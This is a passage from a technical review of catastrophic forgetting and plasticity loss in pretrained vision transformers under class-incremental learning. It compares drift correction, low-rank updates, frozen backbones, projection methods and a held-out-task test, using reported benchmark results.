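| ImageNet-R | 2,400 | 68.56 | 76.85 | 77.05 | 79.54 | 82.74 |
| Cars-196 | about 810 | 54.53 | 46.78 | 74.07 | 79.91 | 83.79 |
| CUB-200 | about 600 | 76.57 | 71.49 | 78.65 | 85.85 | 88.43 |

The slightly nonlinear map recovered 53% of the gap to joint training on CIFAR-100, 60% on ImageNet-R and 67% on Cars-196. It changes only the stored statistics and the head, so the features must already have contained the information needed for the recovered accuracy. If the sequential baseline's head had not been refitted in the same way, some of the gain would come from refitting rather than from correcting the drift.

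The linear map made accuracy worse on cars and birds. It has 768 × 768 entries to estimate, but each bird task has only about 600 images, fewer than the 768 feature dimensions. Lack of data seems to be the problem on cars, because adding unlabelled images from other sources raised accuracy with the linear map from 46.78% to 73.01%.

On the bird dataset, by contrast, neither map gained more than about a point over the sequential baseline, even with the extra images. Distillation, which penalises changes in the features during training, raised accuracy from 76.57% to 86.75% without a map. Preventing the drift worked much better than correcting it afterwards, which suggests that training had damaged features needed to classify the birds. With a MoCo v3 checkpoint, however, the slightly nonlinear map recovered 84% of the gap on the same dataset, so the damage depended on the checkpoint as well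 as on the classes.

Rao and colleagues treat the low final accuracy of plain sequential tuning as evidence of severe forgetting, but they report no learning accuracies to confirm it. Still, the size of the recovery shows that the later mismatch between head and features accounts for much of the lost accuracy on most of these datasets.

### Whether old classes become harder to separate

In *Enhancing Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning through Neural Collapse*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute forgetting to the features instead. They studied ViTs tuned with prompts and adapters and concluded that it "essentially stems from" a loss of linear separability between classes.

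Their evidence comes from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of a classifier. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out evenly. With K classes, after subtracting the overall mean, every pair of class means has a cosine of −1/(K−1), which is −0.11 for ten classes. A score called NC2 measures how far the means are from this arrangement:

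NC2 = ‖ G/‖G‖ − (I − J/K)/√(K−1) ‖

G holds the dot products between the centred class means, I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. A lower NC2 is better. He and colleagues tracked NC2 on VTAB, split into five tasks of ten classes. With each method, NC2 rose for earlier classes as the model learned more tasks.

NC2 is a poor measure of separability because it doesn't measure how widely the images of a class scatter around their mean. With two classes, the centred means always point in opposite directions, so NC2 is exactly zero even if the classes overlap almost completely. Conversely, tight clusters at uneven angles can be perfectly separable and still have a high NC2.

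The ablation results in the same work also weaken the claim. On CIFAR-100, the full method had an NC2 of 0.217 and an average accuracy of 93.51%. Starting without the initial alignment layer, a small module that adjusts the class means, raised NC2 to 0.471 and lowered accuracy by 0.44 points. Removing one of the training losses raised NC2 by 0.018 and lowered accuracy by 0.26 points. If NC2 captured the essence of forgetting, the first change should have lowered accuracy far more than the second, because it raised NC2 fourteen times as much.

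He and colleagues found a correlation between NC2 and average accuracy across methods on VTAB. Better initial learning could produce this correlation as easily as less forgetting could. In another comparison, the fine-tuning methods that clustered the first task's features most tightly also had the highest average accuracy over the sequence, and the first task is learned before anything can be forgotten. They report no learning accuracies that would distinguish the two explanations.

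Comparing all-class probes before and after later training would test the claim directly. The rising probe accuracy under slow fine-tuning and the recovery from drift correction are evidence against the general claim. The bird results suggest that old classes can become less separable, but a model can forget a great deal even when they don't.

### Learning accuracy beside the later fall

Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*, provide the learning accuracies that the other studies lack. Their ViT-B/16, pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, learned four datasets in order and knew at test time which dataset each image came from. In one run they trained all the query, key and value matrices, the attention weights that decide what each vector takes from the others. They compared the results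 with a fresh copy of the checkpoint trained on each dataset alone:

| Dataset | Fresh copy (%) | Sequential model just after learning (%) | Learning gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Flowers | 90.3 | 86.1 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 58.6 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Birds | 73.7 | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| Mean | 76.4 | 59.0 | 17.4 |

By the end of the sequence, average accuracy was 12.7%. The later drop, due to forgetting, was therefore 46.3 points, or 73% of the total shortfall, and the learning gap made up the other 17.4 points. But on birds, the last dataset, the whole 36.9-point shortfall came from poor learning.

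Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues attribute the poor result on aircraft to the loss of pretrained knowledge that would have helped. Plasticity loss could also explain it, because a network that had become harder to train would show the same gap. Sun and colleagues found that, over long task sequences, plasticity loss was faster when all layers kept training. The aircraft experiment used a learning rate of 0.001 with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each gradient. A lower rate would probably have reduced both the learning gap and the later drop.

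### The rank of low-rank updates

The same study also varied the rank r of low-rank updates. Training on each task produced an update BA to every query, key and value matrix, which was added to the pretrained weights before the next task. The rank r is the number of rows of A. For an input x, the update changes the layer's output by B(Ax), so it has no effect on inputs orthogonal to all r rows. A lower rank leaves more input directions unaffected, so the layer's outputs for old images are more likely to stay the same. The study kept the scaling of the updates constant so that changing the rank would not also change the effective learning rate.

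The study reports final accuracy and average forgetting for each rank. Learning accuracy can be estimated from these using the identity from the accuracy matrix, with forgetting multiplied by 3/4 because there are four tasks. For the run that trained the full matrices, the estimate is 60.2%, close to the 59.0% measured directly.

| Rank | Learning accuracy, calculated (%) | Later drop, averaged over four tasks (points) | Final accuracy (%) | Drop on ImageNet classes (points) |
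|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0 | 6.3 | 70.7 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 9.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 78.1 | 12.2 | 65.9 | 16.3 |
| 16 | 77.7 | 15.6 | 62.1 | 20.9 |
| 32 | 77.2 | 20.9 | 56.3 | 29.3 |

Learning accuracy hardly changes with rank, and at every rank it is close to the fresh copies' 76.4%. The fresh copies trained the full matrices, so they are not an exact reference for each rank, but there is no sign of a large learning gap. Almost all the difference between ranks comes from forgetting. At rank 32, the model ended up less accurate than one with a frozen backbone, which scored 62.4%.

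Accuracy measured with the task named leaves out cross-task confusion. To check whether the conclusion holds without task names, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the final features with all the old data. The probe's accuracy was 70.3% at rank 1 and 61.1% at rank 32, so higher ranks had damaged the features as well as their fit with the old heads. In the slow fine-tuning results, by contrast, the head accounted for most of the remaining loss.

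The last column of the table shows forgetting of the 1,000 ImageNet classes learned in pretraining. The class-incremental test doesn't include these classes, so a model can lose accuracy on them and still do well on the test. At rank 32, accuracy fell more on ImageNet than on the four new datasets. This loss matters to anyone who still needs the original classes or expects later tasks to need similar features.

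ImageNet accuracy fell most on classes that resembled the new training data. After a rank-32 update on the car dataset alone, ImageNet accuracy fell by 7%. "Sports car" was the worst-affected class, and minivans, limousines, pickups and tow trucks were among the worst twenty. After training on aircraft, "airliner" was the worst affected. This fits the gradient account, since similar images have similar features and therefore larger inner products. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that the features of these classes moved while the ImageNet head stayed the same, and that the network may even have become better at telling such vehicles apart.

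Low rank did not help a 50-layer residual network in the same way. Its average forgetting stayed between 24.7 and 27.1 points at every rank from 1 to 7. The ViT's advantage depended on low-rank updates, because with full-matrix training it forgot more than the residual network, 63.3 points against 44.6.

### Model size and pretraining

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that larger pretrained models forget much less. They fine-tuned ViTs on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. The smallest ViT, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first task, while ViT-B, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, ViT-B lost 1.8% per task on average and 2.9% at most.

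These losses are small partly because the model had a separate head for each task, so it could not confuse classes from different tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested a shared head, but with the same broad categories in every task. For example, the aquatic mammals were beavers and dolphins in one task and otters and whales in the next. Scale helped there too, though the head never had to add classes. They say that the model learned every task in the ten-task run, but they do not report learning accuracies to compare with a reference.

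Their two-task comparisons do account for new learning. They trained each model on the second task with many learning rates and numbers of steps, then plotted accuracy on the first task against accuracy on the second. The best points form a frontier, which shows the highest first-task accuracy reached at each level of second-task accuracy. The frontier improved with model size, so the larger models did not forget less merely because they learned less.

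Pretrained residual networks still forgot less than randomly initialised ones when Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training them early to match accuracy on the first task, so higher initial accuracy did not explain the difference either. Among the randomly initialised networks, size made no clear difference to forgetting. More pretraining data and longer pretraining both reduced forgetting, but a small ViT pretrained on only a sixteenth of ImageNet-21K's 14 million images lost just 3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 sequence.

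A possible reason is that the features of different classes overlap less. Ramasesh and colleagues measured this overlap as the normalised sum of squared dot products between the features of two classes. It was lower in pretrained networks than in randomly initialised ones and fell further as models grew. By the gradient formula, features closer to right angles should interfere less. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the measure covers only the features that enter the head. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) also found that a network's size has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

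CIFAR is an easy test for these models because its classes resemble parts of ImageNet. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found about 7 points of forgetting on a split of CIFAR, but a 38-point drop in accuracy when pretrained networks learned five diverse image datasets in turn. Pretrained networks still forgot less than randomly initialised ones.

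The more recent *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found that in robot control, larger models forgot less even without pretraining, unlike the residual networks in the 2022 experiments. Enlarging the vision backbone from about 0.5 million to 400 million parameters cut the forgetting score from 0.11 to 0.03. Robot control is only loosely comparable to image classification, however, and the smallest backbone also had a different architecture, so size may not explain the whole drop.

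More pretraining data does not always protect general features. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, then tested it on altered or unusual images. Lower learning rates slowed the loss of robustness, but once the model had fitted the new data, it was much less robust than a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a far smaller dataset.

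## Limits on new learning when updates are restricted

Updating the model freely reduces its accuracy on old classes, so many methods restrict updates. These restrictions can also limit how well the model learns new classes, which looks the same as plasticity loss in the accuracy matrix.

To tell whether restricted updates or plasticity loss is limiting new learning, an analyst can take the weights from just before the new task, remove the restriction and train on that task again. If the model now learns the task as well as a fresh copy of the pretrained checkpoint, the restriction caused the shortfall. If it still learns worse, earlier training has reduced its ability to learn. A backbone that has stayed frozen since pretraining will always match the fresh copy in this test, because its weights haven't changed.

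### Frozen backbones with class averages or ridge regression

The tightest restriction leaves the backbone as it is and computes only a head. SimpleCIL uses the average feature vector of each class. Ridge regression instead solves for all the head's weights at once:

W = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X has one row of features per training image, Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and γ sets the penalty on large weights. Both XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over images, so the model can add each task's contribution, discard the images, and still compute the same head it would have computed from all the data together. Unlike plain averaging, ridge regression also accounts for correlations between features.

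Neither head forgets, so any gap in accuracy from a fully tuned model comes from the frozen features or the simplicity of the head. If images of two car models produce almost the same features, no head can separate them, and training on more tasks will not change that.

### Adaptation on the first task only

A slightly looser restriction lets the backbone adapt to task 1 and freezes it afterwards. Aper, which Zhou and colleagues built on SimpleCIL, trains on the first task for 20 passes, usually through a small added module. It then joins the adapted features to the original ones, giving 1,536 numbers per image instead of 768, and computes class averages from the combined features. It keeps the original features because training on task 1 can overwrite features that that task's classes do not need.

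Later classes benefit only to the extent that they need the same new features as the first classes. The result therefore depends on which classes come first, and the approach can fail badly on longer task sequences. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) reports 90.62% on CIFAR with ten tasks but 3.36% with twenty.

Zhou and colleagues also let the model adapt for the first two, three or more of ten CIFAR-100 tasks before freezing it. Final accuracy was highest when the model adapted on only the first task. They attribute the lower accuracy after more tasks partly to forgetting and partly to old class averages that no longer matched the features. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out gains on new classes from further adaptation, since the harm to old classes could have outweighed them.

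### Shared prompts and separate adapters

L2P's prompt pool is meant to let different images use different prompts, so that learning a new task need not change the prompts used for an old one. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, found that this separation mostly disappears in training. They scored how similar the selected prompts were across test images, with 100 meaning that every image received the same prompt. The score rose from below 30 before training to 96.93 after training on CIFAR-100. Removing the selection step raised accuracy from 85.02% to 86.47%.

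If the pool acts as one shared prompt, its size is the main restriction. Thede and colleagues varied the number of trainable prompt values over more than four orders of magnitude. With too few, the model did little better than a linear head over frozen features, even when it chose only among a task's own classes. Forgetting rose fairly steadily as they added more. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, the best trade-off between learning and forgetting came with about 190 to 19,000 values, a tiny fraction of the backbone's 86 million weights.

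EASE trains a separate adapter for each task and combines the features from all of them. A new adapter doesn't need to preserve performance on old tasks, so only its size and the frozen backbone limit what it can learn. However, each adapter trains only on images from its own task, so it may miss features that would separate that task's classes from those of other tasks. The model also needs more storage and computation with every task.

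Giving each task its own adapter does not guarantee a better final result. Gao, Jia and colleagues, in *Knowledge Memorization and Rumination for Pre-trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning*, compared EASE, which does this, with ACIL, which adapts the backbone on task 1 and then uses ridge regression. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, final accuracy was 87.25% for EASE and 90.33% for ACIL. The methods also have different heads, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adapters.

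### Updates in unused directions

Projection methods can update every weight, but only in ways that keep the outputs for old inputs unchanged. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes an early version, orthogonal gradient descent, which removes from each new gradient the part that lies in the space spanned by old gradients. For a linear layer, projection methods can instead use the space spanned by the layer's old inputs.

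Take a single output w · x. An ordinary training step on a new input x, with error e and learning rate η, changes w by −ηe x. If P is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the old inputs, the restricted step is

Δw = −ηe (I − P)x

This change is orthogonal to every old input, so the old outputs stay the same. It moves the output for the new input by ηe xᵀ(I − P)x, whereas an unrestricted step would move it by ηe xᵀx.

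Here is how the room runs out in a layer with four inputs, if each task has one typical input:

| Task | Input | Free directions before training | Part of the input that is free | Effect of a restricted step | Effect of a free step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
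| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns are in units of ηe. By task 5 the layer cannot learn anything, yet it has lost no plasticity. Without the projection, the next step would move the output by 2 units, as in a new layer, but it would also change the outputs for some of the old inputs.

A layer can stop learning even while free update directions remain. *TRGP* (2022) describes a case where a new task's inputs lie entirely within an old task's input space. The projected gradient is then zero, so the layer does not change.

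Most layers of ViT-B/16 take inputs with 768 entries, so their inputs can vary in 768 independent directions. Real inputs vary at least slightly in nearly all of them, so projection methods use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions and protect only those. If each task added 50 protected directions, fifteen tasks would use up 750 and leave 18 for the sixteenth. Tasks with similar images would add fewer, but much of each new input would then lie in directions where updates are already blocked. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) criticizes these methods for leaving less and less space for learning later tasks, and for struggling most when the inputs of different tasks overlap.

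*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* found that overlap between tasks affected how well models learned later tasks from ten examples. AGEM, a projection method, did well on a version of CIFAR-100 whose tasks overlapped little and poorly on an ordinary ten-task split. Accuracy on the current task, the usual measure, was about the same for all methods and did not reveal this difference.

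*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) tested O-LoRA, which pushes each low-rank update away from the directions of earlier ones, in language models trained on a monthly stream of facts. The overlap between new and old updates rose almost linearly, from 0.0020 at the second update to 0.0476 at the twenty-third. This is consistent with free directions becoming scarce, but it doesn't show how soon a vision transformer would run short of them or how much accuracy it would lose.

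Exact projection is also harder in transformers. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* that attention is nonlinear and that the normalisation layers shift the distribution of the prompts. They therefore derive separate conditions for protecting old outputs and satisfy them approximately. *Replay-Free Continual Low-Rank Adaptation with Dynamic Memory* (2024) protects only the directions that affect the class token, because only that token reaches the head. This leaves more room for new learning but cannot guarantee that the token stays unchanged in every layer.

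Other methods relax the constraint or add space. *MLoRA* (2026) chooses directions in which the current task responds strongly compared with earlier tasks, but does not require the earlier response to be zero. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) gives each task a separate subspace and enlarges the matrix when it needs to fit more tasks. An enlarged matrix can learn again without changes to its optimiser or old weights, as one would expect if lack of space was the problem.

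### Convolutional networks with nearly static features

Before pretrained transformers became standard, Kim and Han showed how much new learning popular methods could give up. Their 18-layer residual network, which learned 500 ImageNet classes and then five groups of 100, kept 20 stored images per old class. With a new head fitted on the full data for all 1,000 classes, the backbones scored as follows:

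| Method | Backbone after 500 classes (%) | Backbone after 1,000 classes (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning with stored images | 60.4 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| iCaRL | 61.8 | 53.9 | −7.9 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | +0.7 |
| SSIL | 62.5 | 63.5 | +1.0 |
| POD | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 |
| AANet | 62.5 | 62.8 | +0.3 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| DER | 60.0 | 66.9 | +6.9 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | +10.4 |

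The five methods in the middle rows penalise changes to old outputs or features. Their backbones retained what they had learned but barely improved after training on 500 further classes. Naive fine-tuning shows that the network could still learn, since its features for each new group of classes were best right after training on that group and then deteriorated. The lack of improvement therefore points to the restrictions rather than to a network that had become hard to train.

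DER adds a complete new backbone at every stage and freezes the old ones. It improved because it had new weights to train, so its success does not show whether the old weights were still trainable. Kim and Han found that copying only the last group of layers worked better, reaching 68.4% with far less computation.

They also froze the backbone after the first 500 classes and trained only new heads. With the heads learned in sequence, this reached a final accuracy of 60.5%, higher than all of the published methods except DER. A method can therefore rank near the top without learning any new features.

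The first 500 classes had not taught the network all it needed, because joint training with the other 500 raised accuracy by ten points. The improvement was also limited with a smaller first stage. When the sequence started with 100 classes, AFC's refitted accuracy rose from 42.1% to only 48.8%, while joint training reached 70.8%. Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet-100. POD, SSIL and AFC had the highest accuracy of the methods they tested but not the best features. Cha and colleagues attribute the high scores to heads that suited those features well.

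The comparison with a refitted head applies to pretrained ViTs better than the numbers do. A viT trained on 14 million varied images starts with much more useful features than a residual network that knows 500 classes, so keeping those features fixed may limit new learning less. However, Kim and Han took their new classes from the same collection as the old ones. A ViT may face images quite unlike those it trained on, and fixed features could then limit it more.

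### How far frozen features go

The frozen backbone looked surprisingly strong in the first ViT comparisons. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features. This method reached 83.70% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost level with L2P's 83.83%, but only 55.56% on ImageNet-R, six points below L2P.

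Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to seven datasets, with these final accuracies (in %) for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

| Dataset | L2P | Frozen, class averages | Adapted on task 1, best version | Gain from adapting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.93 | 81.26 | 85.15 | 3.9 |
| CUB-200 | 56.25 | 86.73 | 86.73 | 0.0 |
| VTAB | 77.10 | 84.38 | 85.36 | 1.0 |
| OmniBenchmark | 64.69 | 73.15 | 74.47 | 1.3 |
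| ImageNet-R | 59.22 | 54.55 | 64.33 | 9.8 |
| ObjectNet | 52.19 | 53.59 | 56.64 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 38.48 | 49.44 | 51.48 | 2.0 |

OmniBenchmark covers many kinds of objects and scenes, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. L2P scored lower than the frozen baseline on six of the seven datasets, although it had more freedom to adapt. Its prompts may still have learned something, because L2P also trains its head in sequence, which could also have lowered its scores.

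Thede and colleagues added a linear head trained in sequence on frozen features, which makes the comparison with prompts fairer. Their simplest prompt method, OnlyPrompt, uses the same kind of head and trains a few shared prompts on every task. The third column below adapts prompts on the first task only and then uses RanPAC, whose head expands the features at random before computing class statistics:

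| Dataset | Frozen, class averages (%) | Frozen, linear head (%) | First-task prompts, RanPAC (%) | Prompts on all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.3 | 70.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| CUB-200 | 85.1 | 74.6 | unstable | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 53.3 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| ObjectNet | 51.2 | 55.1 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.3 | 49.8 | 47.4 | 55.0 |

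With the linear head, training prompts on all tasks added 5 to 6 points on the last three datasets and nearly 7 on birds, although frozen class averages did even better on birds. Thede and colleagues found that the linear head was more accurate than class averages within each bird task but less accurate across tasks, because it favoured recent classes and confused closely related birds. The prompts had probably helped the model learn, but the head's bias hid the benefit.

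On ImageNet-R, classifying with a linear head instead of class averages improved results by 12.7 points without any change to the backbone. This is another case in which a weak head makes freezing the backbone look more harmful than it is.

### Letting the backbone adapt to every task

In *Adapt before Continual Learning* (2025), Lu and colleagues loosened the restriction directly. Their procedure, ACL, gives the whole backbone one pass over each task's data before an existing method takes over. For an image x of class y, the adaptation loss is

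−log [ exp(cos(φ*(x), p(y))/τ) / Σ exp(cos(φ*(x), p(j))/τ) ]

where φ*(x) is the adapted feature vector, p(j) is the average feature vector of class j before adaptation, and the sum runs over the task's classes. A low τ, here 0.1, makes small differences in similarity count for more. The loss draws each image towards the place its class already occupied and away from the other classes.

Lu and colleagues prove that the error rate on the current task is at most the average loss divided by log 2. They also argue that anchoring images to their old class averages limits how far features move. The anchoring argument covers only images of the current task, so evidence that the model retains old classes must come from the experiments.

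With tasks of 20 classes, adding ACL to six methods raised their final accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on ImageNet-R, 6.3 on ImageNet-A and 1.2 on ObjectNet. RanPAC, a strong method even without ACL, rose from 58.16% to 64.45% on ImageNet-A, but MOS lost 2.69 points on ObjectNet. In most of the tested combinations, the network could learn more than the original method allowed, as expected if restricting updates limits new learning.

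Using class averages as the head for every model makes it possible to see how much of the gain needs more than one task:

| Backbone | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen throughout | 61.35 | 49.24 |
| Adapted on task 1 only, best version | 70.07 | 51.74 |
| Adapted on every task with ACL | 73.93 | 56.88 |

Adapting on the first task gave about 70% of the full gain on ImageNet-R but only a third on ImageNet-A, probably because the drawings, sculptures and cartoons in ImageNet-R share a style that the model can learn from one task, while the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A have less in common. The two adapted rows use different losses, so the difference between them is not due to the number of tasks alone. However, in a separate test with ACL's own loss, adapting on only the first task was again worse than adapting on every task.

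Lu and colleagues left out CIFAR-100, CUB-200, OmniBenchmark and VTAB because their images are closer to the pretraining data. Gao and colleagues tested two of these with MoAL, which starts from ACIL and lets its adapter keep learning. During each task, a copy of the adapter trains freely. After every pass, the real adapter keeps 99.9% of its own values and takes 0.1% from the copy. Over 80 passes, it moves at most about 8% of the way toward the copy's values, so its updates are still tightly restricted. MoAL then corrects the stored class averages for the change in features and retrains the head on artificial features of old classes.

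| Dataset, ten tasks | ACIL, frozen after task 1 (%) | MoAL (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.33 | 90.49 | 0.2 |
| OmniBenchmark | 77.06 | 78.61 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.38 | 79.33 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 60.90 | 64.06 | 3.2 |

Continued adaptation made no real difference on CIFAR-100, and MoAL finished 0.4 points behind with twenty tasks. The gains on other datasets come from both new learning and better handling of old classes. Gao and colleagues separated these effects using accuracy averaged over the whole task sequence. On ImageNet-R, the slowly moving adapter alone raised this average from 81.21% to 84.27%, and retraining on artificial features added only another 0.2 points. On ImageNet-A, the adapter added 1.7 points and the retraining added 1.6.

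In another experiment, the adapter was trained without the slow averaging. Accuracy on new classes rose well above that of the frozen version, while accuracy on old classes fell. The frozen model's weakness on new classes disappeared once its adapter could be updated, which is direct evidence against plasticity loss as the cause.

More recent results on ImageNet-R are less favourable to continued adaptation. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026) trained adapters in a ViT-B/16 with data spread over several devices. Training them on the first task and then freezing them gave nearly all the benefit of adapting on every task. This partly agrees with the class-average results above, where the first task supplied most of the gain on ImageNet-R. The method's head relies on statistics collected from earlier tasks, so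 if the features changed later, the mismatch could have cancelled out some of the new learning.

### Whether a frozen model has lost anything

A frozen model arguably has no plasticity problem if its features already separate the new classes. Updating more weights would then bring no benefit, and a low number of updates would be a sign of good pretraining. An analyst can check whether the features suffice by measuring intransigence, the gap in new-class accuracy between the frozen model and a jointly trained model whose weights could all change.

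On data close to the pretraining images, the objection mostly holds. Janson and colleagues reached 83.70% on CIFAR-100 using class averages, 9.5 points below the fully tuned ViT-B/16 of Zhang and colleagues, but much of that gap is due to the simple head. With DINOv2 and a stronger head, Momeni and Liu found a gap of only 1.5 points. *TAP* (2026) also reports competitive results from frozen CLIP encoders, using class statistics and the written class names.

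On ImageNet-R, class averages reached 55.56% and the fully tuned model 79.60%, a gap of 24 points. The 2026 study with data on several devices used a better head on a fully frozen ViT-B/16 and reached 66.04%, which narrows the gap to about 13.6 points. These figures come from different studies with somewhat different training, so the remaining gap is only approximate, but it is still far larger than the corresponding gap on CIFAR-100. It cannot be plasticity loss, because the frozen weights are those of the original checkpoint.

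The checkpoint matters as much as the dataset. On Stanford Cars, Thede and colleagues' frozen ViT-B/16 scored 35.6% with class averages, whereas a similar ViT reached 80.31% in Zhang and colleagues' joint training. Momeni and Liu's frozen DINOv2 almost exactly matched its fully tuned version on the same dataset, although its stronger head also contributed to the difference between the two frozen models.

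Distance from the pretraining data is thus a useful first guess at how much freezing limits new learning, but a poor measure of it. Lu and colleagues judged distance by how accurately class averages of frozen features classify images, which puts ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet far from ImageNet. That accuracy also depends on the head and on how difficult the images are. Thede and colleagues instead used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares feature statistics between two image collections. By this measure, ObjectNet (82.3) is much farther from ImageNet than ImageNet-A (51.4) and ImageNet-R (55.7) are, yet it gained the least from ACL.

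The same distance also did not predict how much of the model should be trainable. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have similar distances, but accuracy on ImageNet-R stopped improving at about 38,000 prompt parameters, while accuracy on ImageNet-A kept improving past 150,000. *CIFNet* (2025) found another exception to the simple rule. A pretrained model that kept updating its backbone had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, while frozen backbones did best on ImageNet-100.

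## Testing whether the transformer has become harder to train

A backbone that trains on task after task may gradually lose some of its ability to learn, while a frozen one keeps it in full. Repeating the next task with all restrictions lifted gives a first indication of this loss. But because the next task changes at every stage and some tasks are harder than others, following a trend along the sequence requires one fixed task that the model never otherwise trains on.

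### The held-out-task test

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define plasticity loss as a decline in a model's ability to improve on new data with a fixed amount of training. They trained language models from random weights on eight languages in turn, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and discarded the copy so Vietnamese would still be new the next time.

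In the running example, the test could go as follows:

1. Set aside ten CIFAR-100 classes before the sequence starts, which leaves nine tasks of ten classes.
2. Save the weights before task 1 and after tasks 3, 6 and 9.
3. Copy each checkpoint, make all its weights trainable, and give it a new head for the ten held-out classes.
4. Train each copy on the held-out classes with a fresh optimiser and the same number of steps, at several learning rates.
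5. Compare each later checkpoint with the original pretrained one, using the best learning rate for each.

The fresh optimiser matters because optimisers such as AdamW scale their steps using running averages of past gradients. Averages left over from task 9 could badly scale the first steps on the held-out task, even if the weights were as trainable as before. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before every task, so the decline they measured must come from the weights.

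The test needs several learning rates because the best rate can change over the task sequence. Suppose that at 0.0001 the pretrained checkpoint reaches 97% on the held-out classes and the task-9 checkpoint reaches 92%, while at 0.0003 both reach 96%. The gap is 5 points at the lower rate but 1 point when each checkpoint uses its best rate. A method that keeps the lower rate throughout would still lose 5 points, but raising the rate to 0.0003 for the task-9 checkpoint would recover 4 of them.

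The most recent task can also distort the result. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that models learned Vietnamese better right after English and worse right after Japanese, and these differences often hid the relatively small effect of plasticity loss, so they based their finer measurements on languages that helped with Vietnamese to a similar degree. In CIFAR-100, a model that has just trained on buses may learn held-out trucks more easily, so the analyst should repeat the test with several held-out tasks and class orders.

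Testing one held-out task with four checkpoints, four learning rates and three random seeds takes 48 short runs. At about 780 steps each, the runs total about 37,000 steps, roughly five times as many as the ten-task sequence.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

A low test score on the held-out task can mean that the model could not fit the training images, or that it fitted them but did not generalise to new ones. Recording training accuracy as well separates the two. Here are constructed results for the task-9 checkpoint, with two reference models:

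| Starting weights | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | 100 | 97 |
| Random weights | 99 | 55 |
| After task 9, outcome A | 100 | 93 |
| After task 9, outcome B | 85 | 50 |

In outcome A the model fits the images easily but generalises 4 points worse than the pretrained checkpoint, probably because training on earlier tasks damaged some general features. In outcome B the model cannot fit images that a randomly initialised network can. Lost features cannot explain this, because the random network has no learned features.

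For a pretrained model, the random network is therefore a useful lower baseline in this test, although it is a poor reference for measuring intransigence. A checkpoint that learns worse than the random network has clearly become harder to train, while one that falls between the two references may have lost features, trainability or both.

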